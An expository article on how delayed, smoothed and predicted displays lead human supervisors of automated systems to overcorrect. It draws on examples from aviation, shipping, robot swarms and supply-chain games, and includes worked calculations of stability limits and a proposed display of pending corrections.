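# Delayed, smoothed and predicted displays in supervisory control, and their effect on overcorrection

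## Overcorrection, and the ways a display can differ from the system

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed, instead of steering it continuously. Ship's officers do this when the autopilot is engaged, as do chemical plant operators and people in charge of groups of robots. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, traced the name to an analogy with managing people. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries. Here a computer replaces the staff, so the supervisor mostly sees the system through a display of information that the computer has already selected, averaged or combined.

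A display can differ from the system by showing its state some seconds ago, an average that smooths out fast movements, how quickly a value is changing, or a forecast. Each of these changes how people correct the system. The fault that matters most here is overcorrection, which is a correction that is too large, too frequent or held too long, so that the system passes its target or somebody has to make a correction in the opposite direction. The opposite fault is undercorrection, a correction that is too small, too late or missing when the system needed one.

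### The loop, and where time enters it

Supervision runs in a loop. A disturbance or an earlier command changes the system, a sensor measures the change, and the display shows it. The supervisor compares the display with the goal and decides whether to act. Any command travels to the system, the system responds, and the sensor measures the response. *Manual Control I*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on human factors engineering, describes the same loop for a pilot and adds that the pilot doesn't need to respond while there is no error. But the pilot can only go by the error on the display, which may differ from the aircraft's actual error.

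Delay is the fixed time between an event and its appearance on the display, or between a command and its arrival. The International Maritime Organization's *Adoption of the revised performance standards for radar equipment*, the standard for ships' radar, defines the display's part of this delay, latency, as "the delay between actual and presented data". Transmission and processing add delay in both directions. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) put ten seconds of delay in each direction between a person and 40 simulated robots, so someone who ordered a new heading saw no robot begin to turn for twenty seconds.

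Lag is the gradual response of a system or instrument, which starts at once but takes time to complete. On the MIT slides, a pure delay shifts the whole response later without changing its shape, while a lag changes the shape. With a lag, the output covers about 63 percent of the distance to its final value in one "time constant" (the usual measure of a lag) and the rest ever more slowly. Both the sensor and the system itself add lag.

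The vertical speed indicator of a light aircraft has lag without delay. It measures air pressure through a narrow leak. According to Pilotfriend's *vertical speed indicator (VSI)*, a page for student pilots, the needle shows a change of direction immediately but takes six to nine seconds to settle on a reliable rate. A pilot who glances at it one second into a descent can see that the aircraft is going down but reads the wrong rate. Avsec's *Instrument flying introduction*, a New Zealand teaching sheet, says that all flight instruments lag but only this one lags enough to matter.

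People also take time to respond. MIT OpenCourseWare gives delays of 150 to 300 milliseconds for tracking a simple system and 400 to 500 for a sluggish one, with a maximum of about two corrections a second. This is a large share of the total delay for a pilot holding an aircraft steady in gusts, but it is very small compared with the twenty seconds in the robot experiment.

A display does not show its own delay unless it is designed to. A radar picture that froze a minute ago looks much like a live picture of a quiet sea, so the International Maritime Organization's standard forbids a radar set from continuing to display a frozen picture after it loses the radar signal.

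### A shower that warms late

*The shower equation* (Budd, 2021) describes a familiar example of overcorrection. A bather finds the water too cold and turns up the hot tap. The water stays cold because the hot water is still in the pipes, so the bather turns the tap up again.

In a made-up example, the water is at 33°C, the bather wants 38°C, and water takes ten seconds to travel through the pipe. The bather first turns the tap up by the missing five degrees. Five seconds later the water is still at 33°C, so the bather adds another five. At ten seconds the first turn takes effect and the water reaches 38°C. At fifteen seconds the second turn takes effect and the water reaches 43°C.

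Neither turn was too large for the error the bather could feel, but the bather made two turns for one error. At the five-second mark, the first turn was a pending correction, meaning one already ordered whose effect does not yet show. A bather who kept track of it would have left the tap alone. Without keeping track, the bather will now turn the tap down, probably twice, and get cold water.

In Budd's equation, whether the temperature settles depends on the strength of the bather's reaction multiplied by the delay. This strength can be expressed as the correction share, the fraction of the displayed error that the supervisor removes at each step. Engineers call it gain. A bather with a slow pipe can correct a smaller share of the error each time or wait ten seconds between adjustments, but either remedy means spending some extra time in cold water.

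### Too large, too frequent, held too long

The bather corrected too often. A correction can also be too large, as when somebody turns the tap up by eight degrees to fix an error of five. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, a high gain in direct steering takes little effort but makes overshoot (how far the system passes its target after a correction) likely, and people track with the least error at intermediate gains. Lag in the system makes a high gain more dangerous.

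The typical mistake in controlling heavy objects is holding a correction too long. A ship's rate of turn builds while its rudder is over. If the helmsman holds the rudder there until the compass reads the new course, the ship will still be turning and will overshoot. The helmsman then needs opposite rudder, which is a reversal, a command opposite to the previous one. The MIT slides describe systems of large mass as sluggish, unstable when a person tries to track with them, and in need of a series of reverse corrections. The first rudder angle may have been moderate, but the helmsman held it too long because the compass showed the ship's heading and not how fast it was turning.

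Lag in a vertical speed indicator can lead pilots to correct too much or too little, so fewer corrections don't always mean a better display. Aerocorner's *The Vertical Speed Indicator*, a trade site's explainer, describes overcorrection under direct control. Pilots who do not know about the lag keep correcting because the needle has not caught up, and the aircraft's vertical speed swings above and below the rate they are trying to hold. A notice from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes an accident with the opposite problem. An MD-88 airliner on approach struck the approach lights and the end of the runway deck. Its rate of descent had averaged about 700 feet per minute but began to increase in the last twelve seconds. The pilot who was not flying read the instrument and called out 700, when the accident investigators calculated that the aircraft was sinking at about 1,200.

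The investigators listed the lack of instantaneous vertical speed information as a contributing cause. One probable cause was the flying pilot's misperception of where the aircraft was relative to the runway. Still, the instrument showed an acceptable vertical speed when a correction was needed. The training literature gives a lag of six to nine seconds, though the airliner's own may have differed. A lag of about that length would have lasted at least half of the time the crew had left.

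People also misjudge change when the instrument adds no lag. In the brain-imaging experiment reported in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, participants saw a series of signals and judged whether the process behind them had changed. They overreacted most often when the signals were noisy and the environment was stable, and underreacted when the signals were precise and the environment was unstable. Participants did not steer or supervise anything, so the result is only suggestive for control rooms. If the pattern holds there, a cleaner signal would prevent some needless corrections when the plant is stable, but would not by itself make people react quickly enough when it is unstable.

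### Steering and supervising

In most experiments on delayed, smoothed or predicted displays, people steered directly, with a hand on the control throughout. Sheridan and Hennessy, by contrast, describe a supervisor's behaviour as "intermittent more than continuous". They divide the work into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring the result with small adjustments, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. Feedback is quick within the monitoring step, slower between an intervention and the next instruction, and slowest between learning and planning.

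Findings about steering therefore apply only partly to supervisory control. The feedback loop is the same, and a supervisor can just as easily forget a pending correction. The first difference is that a supervisor acts in separate steps and can often wait between them, while a pilot seconds from the runway can't pause in the same way. In Walker and colleagues' study, 21 participants acting as supervisors issued an average of 17.76 commands per mission with the delay and 27.81 without it. Delay therefore does not automatically make supervisors busier, but it still hurt their performance. They found an average of 16.71 of the 40 hidden targets with the delay and 19.86 without it.

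The system under a supervisor also corrects itself. In the same experiment, each robot misread a new heading by a random angle, then adjusted every two seconds towards the average heading of its neighbours, until the connected robots all moved the same way. A new command brought the errors back, and the averaging had to start again. A command of the right size could therefore do harm by coming too soon, which does not happen in the shower. Walker and colleagues used the term neglect benevolence for the property that a system performs better if its supervisor waits for a time before giving the next command.

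In *Ironies of Automation*, an analysis of industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that an automatic controller can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. The display may be current and accurate, but the value stays near its target only because the controller is making larger and larger corrections. The supervisor sees no error and does nothing.

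At that point the supervisor may have to take over by hand, and the findings on direct steering then apply in full to someone who is out of practice. Bainbridge cites studies of process operators moving a plant to a new level, in which experienced operators made the change smoothly with the fewest possible actions, while inexperienced ones made the output oscillate around the target. She argues that gain and timing are among the first refinements of skill to fade, so a formerly expert operator who has only been monitoring may set the process oscillating, and then struggle to tell whether odd readings come from a fault or from the last correction. The studies covered manual operators, and Bainbridge infers that the same problem affects supervisors who are out of practice. The inference is reasonable, and it means that a display for supervisors has to work for someone steering by hand in an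 emergency.

### Three meanings of "stabilised"

A "stabilised" display is one that somebody has made steadier, but there are three unrelated ways to do that.

The simplest way a display can differ from the system is smoothing. A smoothed display shows an average or filtered value, which removes fast variation. Because an average includes older readings, it lags behind real changes. The designer adds this lag deliberately in exchange for a steadier display.

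On ships, "stabilised" usually refers to a fixed frame of reference. An unstabilised radar picture keeps the ship's heading at the top, so the whole coastline swings round the screen when the ship turns, and land and other echoes can smear, according to the Nautical Institute's *Navigating the radar*. A set that uses a gyrocompass as its reference can keep north at the top, so the coast keeps its orientation. This removes nothing from the data and need not add any delay. It does depend on the compass, and the International Maritime Organization's standard requires a set to switch to the unstabilised picture within a minute if its compass reference fails.

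Radar sets can also show speed and course relative to either the seabed (ground stabilisation) or the surrounding water (sea stabilisation). The Nautical Institute prefers ground stabilisation for keeping a ship in a tidal channel but advises caution when using it to track other vessels, because the current affects heading and aspect. An officer who mistakes one mode for the other could correct a drift that does not matter to the task or miss one that does. The standard requires the set to indicate clearly which mode is in use.

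A display of a robot group can be steady because it shows the state the group will settle into. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, had people decide when to redirect a group of robots that was still changing formation. Participants learned to come close to the best moment, and displays that showed the quantities on which the robots were converging could improve their performance. Unlike a smoothed display, which lags behind the system, this kind shows a future state, and it is accurate only if nothing interrupts the settling. A supervisor who took it for the present state might think the job was finished before it was.

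### The designer's choices

The designer of a supervisor's display has to decide how old the data may be and whether the supervisor can see its age. A separate decision is how much fast variation to smooth out and how much lag to accept in return. The display can also show how fast a value is changing, which a helmsman needs to know to take the rudder off in time. It can show a prediction of where the system is heading too, which helps as long as the assumptions behind it hold.

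## Working out how large a correction the delay allows

How small a supervisor's correction share has to be depends on the total delay round the loop, so the designer has to measure that delay first.

### Measuring the total delay

To measure the delay, an engineer makes a known change, such as pouring warm water over a temperature probe, and uses one clock to record when the change happens and when the display shows it. Typing a test value into the software is easier but leaves out the sensor's delay. A display that refreshes every ten seconds may show the change at once or almost ten seconds late, so the engineer repeats the test at different points in the refresh cycle and records both the average and the longest delay.

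The total delay is the display delay plus the time the supervisor takes to decide and the time between the command and the system's first response. As a quick check, the engineer can order a small change and time how long the display takes to show it. This measurement covers the command path and the display, but not the decision time. On a recording of the test, the delay is the flat part before the displayed value starts to change, and any lag comes after it.

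Calculating the delay from distance alone can understate it. Sheridan, Bürki-Cohen and Corker's *Human Transient Into-the-Loop Simulation for NGATS*, on computer simulations for a planned US air traffic system, mentions data links to low Earth orbit with round trips of several seconds. Data processing causes this delay, before the radio signal's travel time is counted.

Decision time is the hardest part to estimate. A person who is steering decides in a fraction of a second, but supervisors who have only been watching need much longer to understand what is happening. Sheridan and colleagues reproduce the recovery times of three-person nuclear reactor teams that faced a sudden loss of coolant in a simulator. The times fit a lognormal curve, with most values near the low end and a few very long. A designer who wants the limit to hold for nearly every team therefore has to use a time well above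 the average.

Suppose a change takes eight seconds to reach the display, the supervisor takes five seconds to decide, and the valve responds seven seconds after the command. The total delay is twenty seconds. If the supervisor corrects every ten seconds, each correction is based on information that is two steps old.

### Half the error, two steps late

In this worked example, the error has long been 10 when the supervisor starts correcting it. The display shows the error from two steps earlier, and at each step the supervisor subtracts half of the displayed error. Each correction takes effect by the next step. For simplicity, the whole delay is in the display, but the errors would be the same if part of it were in the command path.

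| Step | True error | Error on the display | Change ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | −5 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | −5 |
| 3 | −5 | 5 | −2.5 |
| 4 | −7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −7.5 | −5 | +2.5 |
| 6 | −5 | −7.5 | +3.75 |
| 7 | −1.25 | −7.5 | +3.75 |
| 8 | 2.5 | −5 | +2.5 |
| 9 | 5 | −1.25 | +0.625 |

The display reads 10 for the first three steps, so the supervisor orders a change of 5 three times. The second change brings the true error to zero and the third takes it to −5. At step 3 the display shows the effect of the first change and reads 5, so the supervisor orders a further 2.5 in the wrong direction. The supervisor first reverses direction at step 5, three steps after the true error was zero, having by then taken 17.5 off an error of 10.

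The swings die out slowly. They peak at −7.5, then about 5.6, then about −4.1, and the error does not stay within ±1 until step 38.

A supervisor who removes one seventh of the displayed error at each step never overshoots. The error runs 10, 8.6, 7.1, 5.7, 4.5, 3.5 and so on, and is within 1 of the target by step 10. The smaller corrections therefore bring the error this close almost four times sooner. With a share of seven tenths, the error swings to −13.1, then to 15.6, and keeps growing.

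### The limits

Suppose a supervisor corrects continuously, removing a fraction K of the displayed error per second, with a total delay of T seconds. At time t, the error x changes at the rate −Kx(t − T), where x(t − T) is the error T seconds earlier. As in the shower, the outcome depends on KT, roughly the fraction of the displayed error that the supervisor removes before seeing any result.

*Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) gives the limits for an error that has long been constant. The error falls to zero without overshoot if KT is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. If KT is between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the error crosses zero repeatedly, but the swings die out, while above π/2 they grow. With a delay of twenty seconds, the supervisor can remove up to 1.8 percent of the displayed error per second without overshoot, and removing more than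 about 7.9 percent per second makes the swings grow.

Wang (2014) gives a short, elementary proof of the first limit in *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions*. Suppose the error shrinks smoothly, in proportion to e^(λt) for some negative number λ. Putting this into the equation and writing y for λT gives y·e^y = −KT. The left side is never lower than −1/e, so if KT is larger than 1/e, no smoothly shrinking error can satisfy the equation and the error has to oscillate. Wang also shows that the error decays fastest without oscillation when KT is exactly 1/e, so a supervisor who corrects more cautiously than that only takes longer to remove the error. Wang notes that the same value appeared in studies of how houseflies and beetles chase their targets.

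At the second limit, the error keeps swinging by the same amount indefinitely. *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (2022) gives the period of that swing as four times the delay. The display is then a quarter of a cycle behind, so the supervisor sees the largest error, and makes the largest correction, when the true error is zero. If a plant's records show a steady swing with a period of about four times the measured delay, that is a good reason to suspect that the corrections are causing it.

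When the supervisor acts in steps, the limits apply to the correction share. If the display is two steps old, an error can shrink by the same factor z at each step only if the share equals z²(1 − z). For z between 0 and 1, this expression is at most 4/27, or about 0.148, so a share of one seventh (0.143) is just small enough. For a display k steps old, the limit is k^k/(k + 1)^(k + 1).

With a delay of k steps, the swings stop dying out when the share reaches 2cos(kπ/(2k + 1)). Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, credits this result to Levin and May and to Kuruklis. For two steps the limit is about 0.618, so the share of one half in the example was below this limit but far above the first.

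| Age of the display, in steps | Largest share without overshoot | Share at which swings no longer die out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.618 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.285 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.149 |

The first step of delay reduces the safe share the most, from the whole error to a quarter of it. For delays of one step or more, multiplying the shares in the table by the delay plus half a step gives almost exactly the continuous limits. The half step is needed because a supervisor who acts in steps holds each correction for a whole step, which adds half a step to the delay on average.

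### When the system also has lag

These limits assume that the system itself adds no lag. Haskovec also covers an exponentially distributed delay, which is mathematically the same as a simple lag. With such a lag, K times the average delay must be at most 1/4 to keep the error from oscillating, so the largest correction allowed is smaller than for a fixed delay of the same average length. But a simple lag alone never makes the swings grow in this loop, however high the gain.

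Most real systems have both a lag and a delay. Sheridan and colleagues simulated an aircraft that responded to a new setting with a lag of one second. With no delay, it moved smoothly to the setting at a gain of 0.4 and overshot badly at ten times that gain. At a gain of 0.4, adding a delay of one second produced a slight overshoot, and a delay of two seconds produced a larger one. They also tried replacing the delay with a hold, in which each command was kept for a fixed period before looking again. This did slightly less harm than a delay of the same length, but a hold of five seconds made the oscillations grow. The overshoot with a one-second delay is expected, because the method Wang used puts the highest gain without oscillation at about 0.16 when the lag and delay are one second each.

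When Sheridan and colleagues made the lag, the delay and the hold ten times longer and the gain ten times smaller, they got the same curve, stretched over ten times as long. A designer can therefore work out one case and rescale it. If the delay doubles, the supervisor has to halve the gain to keep it safe, and then wait about twice as long for the system to reach its target. At some point that is too slow to be useful, and the designer has to shorten the delay or change the way the supervisor works.

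### The crossover model

Engineers often use the crossover model to predict how a person will behave in such a loop. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974), a review for NATO's aerospace research group, presents the model for pilots who are steering directly. Pilots adjust their behaviour to the aircraft they are flying, so that pilot and aircraft together act roughly like the continuous supervisor above, with one correction rate and one delay.

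The correction rate is the crossover frequency, at which the loop neither amplifies nor weakens a signal going round it. A higher pilot gain raises this frequency. The delay is the pilot's "effective delay", which includes pure delays and the fast lags of nerves and muscles, according to *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020). The model holds only near the crossover frequency, but the loop's behaviour there determines whether it oscillates.

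Display delay adds to the pilot's effective delay. For example, a hypothetical pilot might have an effective delay of 0.3 seconds and a correction rate, or gain, of 3 per second. The product is 0.9, so the pilot overshoots but the swings die out. A display that adds a quarter of a second raises the product to 1.65, which is above π/2, and the swings grow. To get back to 0.9, the pilot has to lower the gain to about 1.6 per second, and will then follow the target more slowly. The model therefore predicts that pilots with a delayed display will either correct more gently and track less closely, or keep their old gain and start to oscillate. A chart in the MIT OpenCourseWare slides shows the same trade-off, with regions of gain and delay that range from sluggish to unstable.

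A designer can measure whether a pilot is adapting to a display delay. *Development and Application of a Hybrid Control Theory Model* describes a system based on the crossover model that continuously tracks a pilot's gain and delay. If the gain falls after the designer adds a display delay, that would mean the pilot is adapting. If it stays the same, the display may lead the pilot to overcorrect.

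### Where supervisors depart from the model

The crossover model describes someone who corrects continuously. Even for pilots, McRuer and Krendel needed a separate "dual-mode" model for the response to a sudden change. For supervisors, the interval between corrections matters as much as their size.

In current air traffic control, as Sheridan and colleagues describe it, a controller gives the pilot a new heading by voice, the pilot sets the autopilot, and nobody keeps changing the setting while the aircraft is turning. They call this "move and wait", meaning that the supervisor makes one change, waits until its effect is complete, and only then looks again. The term comes from the remote control of robots on the moon, where a signal's round trip takes about three seconds.

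The limits on the correction share don't apply to a supervisor who waits to see the result of each correction before making the next, because each reading then includes the effect of all earlier corrections. In the worked example, the supervisor could remove the whole displayed error at step 0 and wait until step 3 for the result. If the correction falls short by a fifth, an error of 2 remains. A second correction with the same shortfall leaves 0.4 at step 4, when the supervisor who removes one seventh at a time still has an error of about 4.5. However, a disturbance during the wait goes uncorrected until the next reading, and a supervisor who doesn't know roughly how the system will respond risks a large mistake with the first correction.

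In simulations by Sheridan and colleagues, continuous correction was stable even with a long delay if the gain was low enough. This doesn't quite support their argument that move and wait is the only stable way to work with such a delay, but the simulations do support the weaker claim that continuous correction becomes too slow to be acceptable. They modelled hypothetical systems with no human participants, so they show what a given delay does to a control loop but not how real controllers would respond to it.

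Supervisors can also learn to allow for the delay, which can remove the need for a small correction share. *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (2022) calls the crossover model a simple fixed representation of pilots working with systems that do not change over time, and proposes a pilot model that adapts and predicts future states. In the worked example, a supervisor who had learned about the delay would see 10 on the display at step 1, subtract the 5 already ordered, and remove half of the remaining 5. The error would then run 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 with no overshoot, even with a share of one half. To do this, the supervisor has to know how old the reading is and which commands it already reflects.

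## Showing how old the data is and which corrections are still pending

People who cannot see how old a reading is, or which of their commands it already reflects, have to find their own way to cope with the delay. Experiments on remote manipulation at MIT in the 1960s recorded how people coped when the delay was long enough to notice.

### Moving, then waiting

Ferrell, an MIT researcher, found that people could work a remote manipulator through a transmission delay, which others had thought impossible. They did it by moving and waiting. McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, tested whether people would do the same with a machine whose speed they controlled. The operator turned two knobs to drive a pair of fingers across a screen, pick up a block and lower it into a hole. The operator controlled the fingers directly, and the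 delay was in the command path, so the fingers responded late.

The operators tried to steer continuously for the first several runs. After some runs with a noticeable delay, they switched to moving and waiting, although nobody had told them to. A newcomer who tried to steer a heavy block through a delay of 3.2 seconds lost control of it, which McCandlish calls classical instability. The block's weight gave it a lag with a time constant of 8.5 seconds.

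In a later series, three operators each completed ten runs at delays of 0, 3.2, 8 and 12.8 seconds. Their average time per run rose from about 85 seconds to 122, 180 and 259. At each delay, the extra time was between 12 and 14 times the delay, which is what one would expect if the operators stopped about a dozen times per run and waited out the full delay each time. Waiting kept the block under control, but it tripled the run time at the longest delay.

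Two of the operators also needed more commands as the delay grew, one going from 20 to 32 and the other from about 22 to 35. The third stayed between 22 and 25. McCandlish saw no obvious reason for the increase, but suggested that irritation with the long waits may have worsened the operators' performance. Walker and colleagues' swarm supervisors issued fewer commands with a delay, so the number of commands alone is a poor sign of how well people are coping.

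The operators could not reliably work out the delay by watching. Two of them refused to believe that a delay of 0.27 seconds existed. Early on, operators made several mistakes because they could not tell delay from the sluggishness of a heavy block. The difference matters because the operator can judge from the block's first movement whether the command was about right only when the block is sluggish, not when its response is delayed.

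McCandlish then gave two operators three automatic routines to supervise: one to grasp and lift the block, one to search for the hole, and one to lower and release the block. With a delay of 12.8 seconds, the routines cut one operator's commands from 24 to 16 and the other's from 32 to about 20. They did not clearly save time. One operator took longer with them, and the other was faster but improved by about as much when he later repeated the task by hand. Both found the work much easier, but they still waited for confirmation after each step. Operators also wanted an occasional picture while a routine was running, to check that it was doing the right thing. A supervisor who hands the details to a machine therefore still needs to know whether a command already sent is working.

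### Delays too short to notice

A pilot holding an aircraft steady cannot stop and wait, and cockpit delays are usually too short to see. King (1993), in *Handling Qualities Effects of Display Latency*, studied such delays in the V-22, a tilt-rotor aircraft whose computers took an average of 211 milliseconds to show a change in attitude on the pilot's display. In a fixed simulator, King varied this delay between about 70 and 400 milliseconds. The pilots controlled the simulated aircraft directly and flew on instruments.

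In the first task, two pilots spent 4.6 hours matching the aircraft's bank angle to a symbol that jumped by ten degrees at a time. Below 140 milliseconds the delay made no real difference. Between 140 and 307 milliseconds the pilots worked harder to hold the attitude they wanted, and above 240 they reported adding extra stick movements to avoid overshooting. Above 307 milliseconds they made gentler corrections. This was close to King's prediction, from the crossover model, that pilots would have to lower their gain at about 317 milliseconds. Tracking error grew by about half a degree for every 100 milliseconds of delay.

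The second task was a landing approach in turbulence and poor visibility, which five pilots flew in 126 recorded runs. Their accuracy showed no trend at delays between 70 and 300 milliseconds and dropped only slightly at 400. But as the delay rose from 140 to 270 milliseconds, their ratings of the aircraft worsened by half a point on the Cooper-Harper scale, a standard scale for how easily an aircraft handles. At 270 milliseconds they were pulsing the stick during small changes of heading, which they had not needed to do at 70. They did not notice that the delay had changed and attributed the difference to "slight changes in aircraft response characteristics".

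If a pilot does not ease off when the delay is longer, the result can be pilot-induced oscillation, a swing that the pilot's own corrections keep going. Suppose the display shows the left wing low. The pilot rolls right, but the aircraft has already come back through level, so the correction pushes it further to the right. By the time the display shows the right wing low, the aircraft is on its way back again. Ricard and Puig (1977), in *Delay of Visual Feedback in Aircraft Simulators*, a review for the US Navy, put the danger point at a delay of about half a cycle, because a correction then adds to the error it was meant to remove. Not all of that delay has to come from the display, because bank angle takes time to build after the stick moves and the pilot takes time to react.

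Ricard and Puig describe a Navy flight trainer that developed such oscillations in roll after engineers added a computer-generated view. The engineers made the simulated aircraft less sensitive to the stick, but this didn't help much. As a temporary fix, they added a dead band so that small stick movements around the centre had no effect. An Air Force simulator with a display delay of 126 to 193 milliseconds had similar trouble, especially in formation flying, where the pilot has to correct quickly and precisely.

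How much delay a pilot can tolerate depends on the aircraft and the task. Ricard and Puig report an informal opinion that the limit for a simulator is between 83 and 125 milliseconds. They also cite experiments in which a delay of 47 milliseconds affected performance with some simulated aircraft, and in which less delay was tolerable when the aircraft was harder to fly. King's figure of 140 milliseconds is higher, probably because pilots on instruments make milder and more deliberate corrections than pilots looking out of the window. A designer who borrows any of these numbers for another system should first compare how fast operators have to make corrections in the two systems.

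Delay may also take up mental capacity. In *An Investigation into the Cognitive Effects of Delayed Visual Feedback* (Day, 2003), 35 people steered a vehicle along tracks in virtual reality with a delay of 0, 400 or 800 milliseconds. In half of the conditions they also did a letter-tracing task meant to occupy visual working memory, which people use to hold and manipulate images for a short time. Day measured tracking error as the squared distance from the centre of the track, summed over the run. A delay of 800 milliseconds raised this total by 27 percent without the letter task and by 34 percent with it.

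Both the delay and the letter-tracing task increased tracking error, and Day concludes that delay disrupts working memory. The evidence for that is indirect, because the delay and the task could harm driving in different ways. If they competed for the same limited memory, the delay should have harmed driving more when people were also tracing letters, but the difference was not statistically significant. The delay also did not significantly reduce the number of letter corners people got right. The thesis does establish that delay makes steering worse, and it gives designers some reason to hesitate before asking a busy operator to do mental arithmetic about the delay.

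### Orders people forget

People overcorrect even in slow systems, where they have time to think and may know that their orders take time to arrive. Sterman (1987) studied this in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* using the Beer Distribution Game, a simulated supply chain in which each player orders stock that arrives after a delay and tries to keep costs down while demand is uncertain. Like supervisors, the players act in separate steps, but no automatic controller manages the stock between their orders.

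The players produced large swings in orders and stock. Like the bather in the shower, they ignored what was already on its way. Sterman illustrates the mistake with a diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives.

To describe what players did, Sterman proposed a rule with three parts:

order = expected losses + a × (desired stock − actual stock) + b × (desired supply line − actual supply line)

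The supply line is everything the player has ordered but not yet received, which corresponds to pending corrections. The number a is the correction share. When b equals a, the player gives orders in transit the same weight as goods on the shelf, and when b is zero, the player ignores orders once they are placed. Sterman reports that the rule explained the players' behaviour well and that they failed to account for orders that had not yet taken effect. In an earlier experiment of his on investment in a simulated economy, the same kind of rule explained an average of 85 percent of the variation in people's decisions. People in that experiment also produced large cycles from inputs that did not oscillate.

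Most players blamed events outside their control for swings that their own orders were causing. The V-22 pilots similarly mistook a slower display for a change in the aircraft. People who think a problem has an outside cause have no reason to correct less.

Uncertainty about demand is not enough to explain the swings. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) ran a version of the game in which every player knew how likely each level of demand was, and they also removed the usual operational causes. Orders still varied more at each step up the supply chain, a pattern called the "bullwhip effect".

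In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989), people adjusted a stock, and each adjustment also had a side effect on the disturbance they were trying to counter. A stronger side effect made control worse, but Diehl could not show that the length of the side effect's delay mattered. He did not vary the delay in the adjustment itself, so the result has little bearing on forgotten orders.

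### A running total

The obvious remedy is to list each pending correction on the screen, with the time it was ordered and the time its effect should appear, and to show their total beside the current reading. In the earlier example of a display two steps late, the screen at step 1 would subtract the pending correction from the reading of 10 and show an expected error of 5 beside it. The supervisor can then avoid the overshoot by correcting half of the expected error each time.

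Even a partial count of pending corrections can remove most of the overshoot. Suppose the supervisor gives them only half their proper weight, so that b in Sterman's rule is half of a. The error then overshoots to −2.4, instead of −7.5 with no count. It stays within 1 of the target from step 7 onwards, compared with step 38 with no count and step 4 with a full count.

These are calculations, and direct tests of such a display on people are hard to find. The beer game shows that people make the mistake the display would prevent, but not that they would use the total if they had it. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002), two groups received their feedback in different formats. The reasons people gave for their decisions showed that they knew what made the task complex, but neither group could deal with it effectively. The study recommends matching the format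 to the thinking the task requires. For pending corrections, that would favour showing the expected error directly over a list the supervisor has to add up, with the list close by for anyone who wants to check the figure.

The total can also be misleading in a system that needs constant topping up. Sterman gives the example of a retailer who wants 1,000 units a week from a supplier that takes six weeks to deliver, and so always needs 6,000 units on order. If a display counted all of these as corrections to the present stock, the retailer would order too little and the shelves would empty. The display should count only the difference from the normal 6,000. If the delivery time doubled, the normal amount would rise to 12,000, and a display that still used 6,000 would again lead the retailer to order too little.

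### When something else changes the system

The expected error is correct only if nothing but the supervisor's corrections has changed the system since the reading. In the next table, the supervisor again corrects half of the expected error, but an outside disturbance adds 8 just after step 0.

| Step | True error | Error on the display | Pending corrections | Expected error | Change ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
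| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | −5 |
| 1 | 13 | 10 | −5 | 5 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 10 | −7.5 | 2.5 | −1.25 |
| 3 | 9.25 | 13 | −3.75 | 9.25 | −4.625 |
| 4 | 4.625 | 10.5 | −5.875 | 4.625 | −2.3125 |

At step 2 the expected error is 2.5 and the true error is 10.5, so the supervisor undercorrects. The disturbance reaches the display at step 3. From then on the expected error matches the true error again, and the supervisor halves it at every step. A single disturbance therefore sets the supervisor back two steps, which is the age of the display, and any supervisor relying on the same late reading would learn of it no sooner.

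The reading at step 3 should have been 5, because it could reflect only the first correction, but it jumped to 13. A display that keeps a record of corrections can show this gap of 8. A gap like this could come from a disturbance or from a correction that never arrived. If a valve had stuck at step 0, for example, the reading would have been 10 and the gap 5. Either way, the supervisor knows that something happened that is not on the list of corrections. Without the expected reading, a supervisor might take 13 for the late effect of an earlier command.

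A steady disturbance is harder to spot. Suppose a leak adds 2 to the error at every step. The supervisor's corrections eventually balance the leak, but the true error settles at 8 while the expected error settles at 4. The difference is the two steps of leakage that have not reached the display. The reading will then be wrong by the same amount at every step, and a supervisor who notices this can order a standing correction of 2 per step to cover the leak. If the supervisor also treats the 4 units of standing correction always on the way as normal, like the retailer's 6,000 units, the error goes to zero.

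### What a time stamp can do

The list needs a rule for when to remove a correction, and applying it requires knowing the age of the reading. If the display in the worked example kept each correction on the list one step too long, it would count the first correction twice at step 3, once in the reading and once in the list. The expected error would be −3.75 when the true error was 1.25, and the supervisor would reverse direction before reaching the target. If the display removed each correction one step too soon, the error would overshoot to −2.8.

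A time stamp on each value makes the rule possible, provided that the designer also knows how long commands take. In the earlier example of measuring a delay, a change took eight seconds to reach the display, and the valve responded seven seconds after the command. The reading on the screen is therefore eight seconds old and can reflect only commands sent at least fifteen seconds ago. A supervisor who saw an age of eight seconds and assumed that the reading already reflected a ten-second-old command would be wrong, and would probably send another. The display should therefore add the two delays itself and mark each command as pending until its effect can show.

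With a lag, a command's effect appears gradually. After one time constant, about 37 percent of the effect is still to come, and the list of pending corrections should still show that remainder. Removing the whole command at the first sign of movement could prompt operators to make the early second correction that their waiting was meant to prevent.

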